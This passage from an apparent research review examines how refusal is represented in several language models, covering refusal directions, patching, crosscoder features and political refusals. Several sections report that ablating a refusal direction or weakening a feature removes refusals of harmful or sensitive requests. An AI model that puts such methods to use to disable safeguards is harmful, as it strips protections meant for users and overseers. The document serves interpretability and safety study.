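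The moral content is mainly harm, but the harm direction accounts for a third of the full effect. Most of what changes refusal between two matched requests remains unidentified, and some of it could be topic or wording.

The Olmo 3 result at layer 16 is based on 42 pairs, 23 original and 19 from a replication. The levelling-off appeared in both sets, but the difference between judgment and refusal is less certain. Reblitz-Richardson gives only one interval for this difference, −0.07 to 0.39, from a slightly different version of the comparison, and estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs.

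In Llama, moral directions affected refusal about as much as they affected judgment. Four directions built from requests of increasing severity captured no more of the moral content behind Llama's refusals than four built from differences in sentiment, so the moral directions were not just a broader measure of harm.

An ablation experiment by Reblitz-Richardson supports the same conclusion. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on 48 moral judgment questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. In Olmo 3 and Qwen, removing the refusal direction changed accuracy no more than removing random directions did. It also eliminated all refusals of a set of harmful requests in those two models, but lowered Llama's refusal rate only from 90% to 47.5%. Arditi and colleagues eliminated nearly all refusals in the earlier Llama 3 8B, but they removed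 the direction throughout the network, while Reblitz-Richardson removed it at one layer.

Qwen falls somewhere in between. Its refusals depend on more than the single harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to determine whether they depend on moral content as broadly as its judgments do.

The evidence for the fourth model, GPT-OSS 20B, is only correlational. During its reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with moral content unrelated to harm. The cosine with harm was 0.977 at the end of the request, but Reblitz-Richardson had computed both directions there from overlapping sets of prompts, so they were bound to be similar. Patching gives causal evidence about refusal signals in the other three models, Olmo 3, Qwen and Llama, but a change in an internal signal is not the same as a change in the reply. Olmo 3 refused only about 17% of the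 most serious requests in a set that varied harmful intent while keeping the wording similar.

#### When the decision becomes fixed

Patching at different layers can also show when a decision becomes hard to change. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in Llama with 36 pairs of borderline requests. At layer 16 of 32, replacing harmless content with harmful content increased the refusal signal by 0.142, while the opposite replacement lowered it by only 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing harmful content did lower the signal at layers 8, 12 and 14. A refusal is evidently settled by layer 16, although adding harmful content there can still turn an answer into a refusal.

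In Olmo 3, removing harmful content still had a clear effect at layer 16. Both models have 32 layers, so the refusal decision can occur at different depths even in models with the same number of layers.

GPT-OSS can change its decision even later. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that treated a harmless request as dangerous, the model refused in 7 of 7 cases. When the reasoning treated a harmful request as acceptable, the model complied in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when the test was repeated. These samples are tiny, but a change in all seven cases is hard to dismiss. The internal refusal signal also moved in the expected direction, but about one in five random directions moved as far, so the only evidence that the decision is reversible is the change in behaviour.

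#### Matching directions with different inputs

The two studies are compatible, because models can have matching refusal directions even if refusal depends on different information. Suppose model A's refusal signal equals a request's score for harm, and model B's is the average of its scores for harm and for general wrongness. A request to make a weapon scores 10 on both, and a request for a recipe scores 0 on both. The two models therefore have identical refusal signals on prompts like these, which researchers normally use to compute a refusal direction. But a request for help writing a cruel but harmless message might score 2 for harm and 8 for wrongness. Model A's signal would then be 2 and model B's would be 5, so B might refuse when A would not.

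Standard test sets combine blatantly harmful requests with ordinary instructions, so they work well for finding a common direction but poorly for finding differences in what refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson's matched pairs are better for finding those differences.

### Similar steps in different components

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the attention heads that connect harm to refusal in Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, using 120 matched pairs of prompts for each model. In each model, one head roughly 40% to 50% of the way through the network seemed to start the refusal signal, and later heads strengthened it. Disabling this head weakened five of six later heads in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

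The common order is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Information in a transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so an early head that affects refusal will often do so through later heads. The effects were also small. Replacing the early head's activation accounted for 1% to 8% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, and Phi still refused all 30 requests with its early head disabled. Disabling 26 heads across several layers reduced Phi's refusals to 18. Frank found candidate heads in nine more models but did not show that any head in one model corresponds to a particular head in another.

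### Refusals that only some models have

All these comparisons start from a behaviour the models share. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for differences without choosing a behaviour first. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once. Their version reserves some features for each model alone. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS 20B with a DeepSeek model.

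In GPT-OSS, the researchers found a feature that controls copyright refusals. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and weakening it stopped real copyright refusals. The researchers had not known about this difference between the two models before this. In Qwen3, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese government's positions. Strengthening it produced official-sounding statements on sensitive topics, and weakening it led the model to answer questions it normally refused.

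To test whether such features were exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred them to the other with a separately fitted linear map, but they didn't reproduce the behaviour. The other model may still have the concept. Llama presumably represents the Chinese government's positions too, but has no matching direction that controls its replies in the same way. The method also produces false positives because it has to fill the reserved features with something, and most of them matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. The broad political feature in Qwen3 is one of the safer findings, since it appeared every time the researchers retrained the crosscoder.

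They found a similar political feature in the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek made that model by further training Qwen3 8B, so the simplest explanation is common ancestry, and the two models should not be counted as independent cases of convergence.

Other studies show that political refusals vary by developer. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in the country concerned, and Chinese-developed models refused more often when the country was China. In Chinese, these models often deflected instead of refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English, so counting only explicit refusals would understate the difference.

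*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared how often models refused 32 questions about sensitive topics in China and 32 similar questions about Western countries. Of the 38 models with usable results, 29 treated the two sets about equally. Baidu's ERNIE and Qwen3 8B refused the questions about China 74 percentage points more often than the others. The pattern doesn't follow nationality exactly, since Amazon's Nova, an American model, had a gap of 38 points. Yi 1.5 9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, refused none of the political questions in English, although classifiers could easily detect political sensitivity in its activations.

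Political refusals also seem to use a different direction from refusals of harmful requests. Frank found cosines close to zero between the two directions in Qwen3, DeepSeek, Phi-4-mini and Yi. In GLM-4, the cosine was 0.93 in an early layer with one set of political prompts but 0.16 with another, so this apparent exception depends on the choice of prompts.

The mechanism behind political refusal is partly the same as the one behind refusal of harmful requests. In Qwen3, ablating a direction computed from questions about Tiananmen Square removed refusals of those questions. But a direction computed from eight political topics together lowered refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%, so a single direction doesn't control political refusal as completely as it controls refusal of harmful requests.

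Frank also ablated Qwen3's political direction in GLM-4 without rotating it. GLM-4 then refused 4 of 48 prompts, compared with 5 before, which is no real change. This doesn't conflict with Bosco and Srinivasan's results, because even a direction from another run of the same model has no effect without a rotation.

General convergence does not easily explain these differences. Capable models can be expected to represent copyright and political sensitivity, because both affect what people write, but the text does not determine whether an assistant should refuse over them. Developers' choices are a more natural explanation, though neither Jiralerspong and Bricken nor *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* identifies the stage of training responsible.

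### Why a new architecture doesn't isolate the cause

Bosco and Srinivasan have good evidence that refusal doesn't require attention. But we can't tell from their results whether Llama and Falcon-Mamba converged or learned similar things from similar data.

Falcon-Mamba and Llama have different architectures, but they probably share most of the other likely causes of a match between their harm directions. Zuo and colleagues trained Falcon-Mamba on 5.8 trillion tokens. Most of the text for the earlier Falcon models came from Common Crawl, as it does for most large open corpora. Nobody outside the two companies can measure how much text Falcon-Mamba and Llama share, but both very likely learned from text about much the same harms. Safety training also taught both models to refuse in similar ways, and Bosco and Srinivasan computed every refusal direction from the same harmful requests and ordinary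 instructions. Under these conditions, we would expect the harm directions to match whether the cause was shared text or general convergence, so the match hardly favours either explanation.

Reblitz-Richardson found that Llama's refusals depend on broader moral content, but the comparison doesn't show why. Olmo 3, Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS differ in pretraining text, safety data, tokenizer and developer, and GPT-OSS is also larger and trained to reason. Any of these differences could be the cause. Safety data can't fully explain differences between families, because Nguyen and colleagues found that different components mattered most in Llama, Gemma and Qwen even after identical safety training.

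To separate the effect of architecture from that of text, researchers could train a transformer and a state-space model on each of two corpora with no shared sources, then teach all four models to refuse using the same human-written examples. If shared text causes the similarity, the transformer and the state-space model trained on the same corpus should resemble each other more than two transformers trained on different corpora do. If models converge regardless of text, changing the corpus should make little difference. Each combination would need several pretraining runs, because Chang and colleagues found that repeating a run with the same architecture and text changes which prompts a model refuses.
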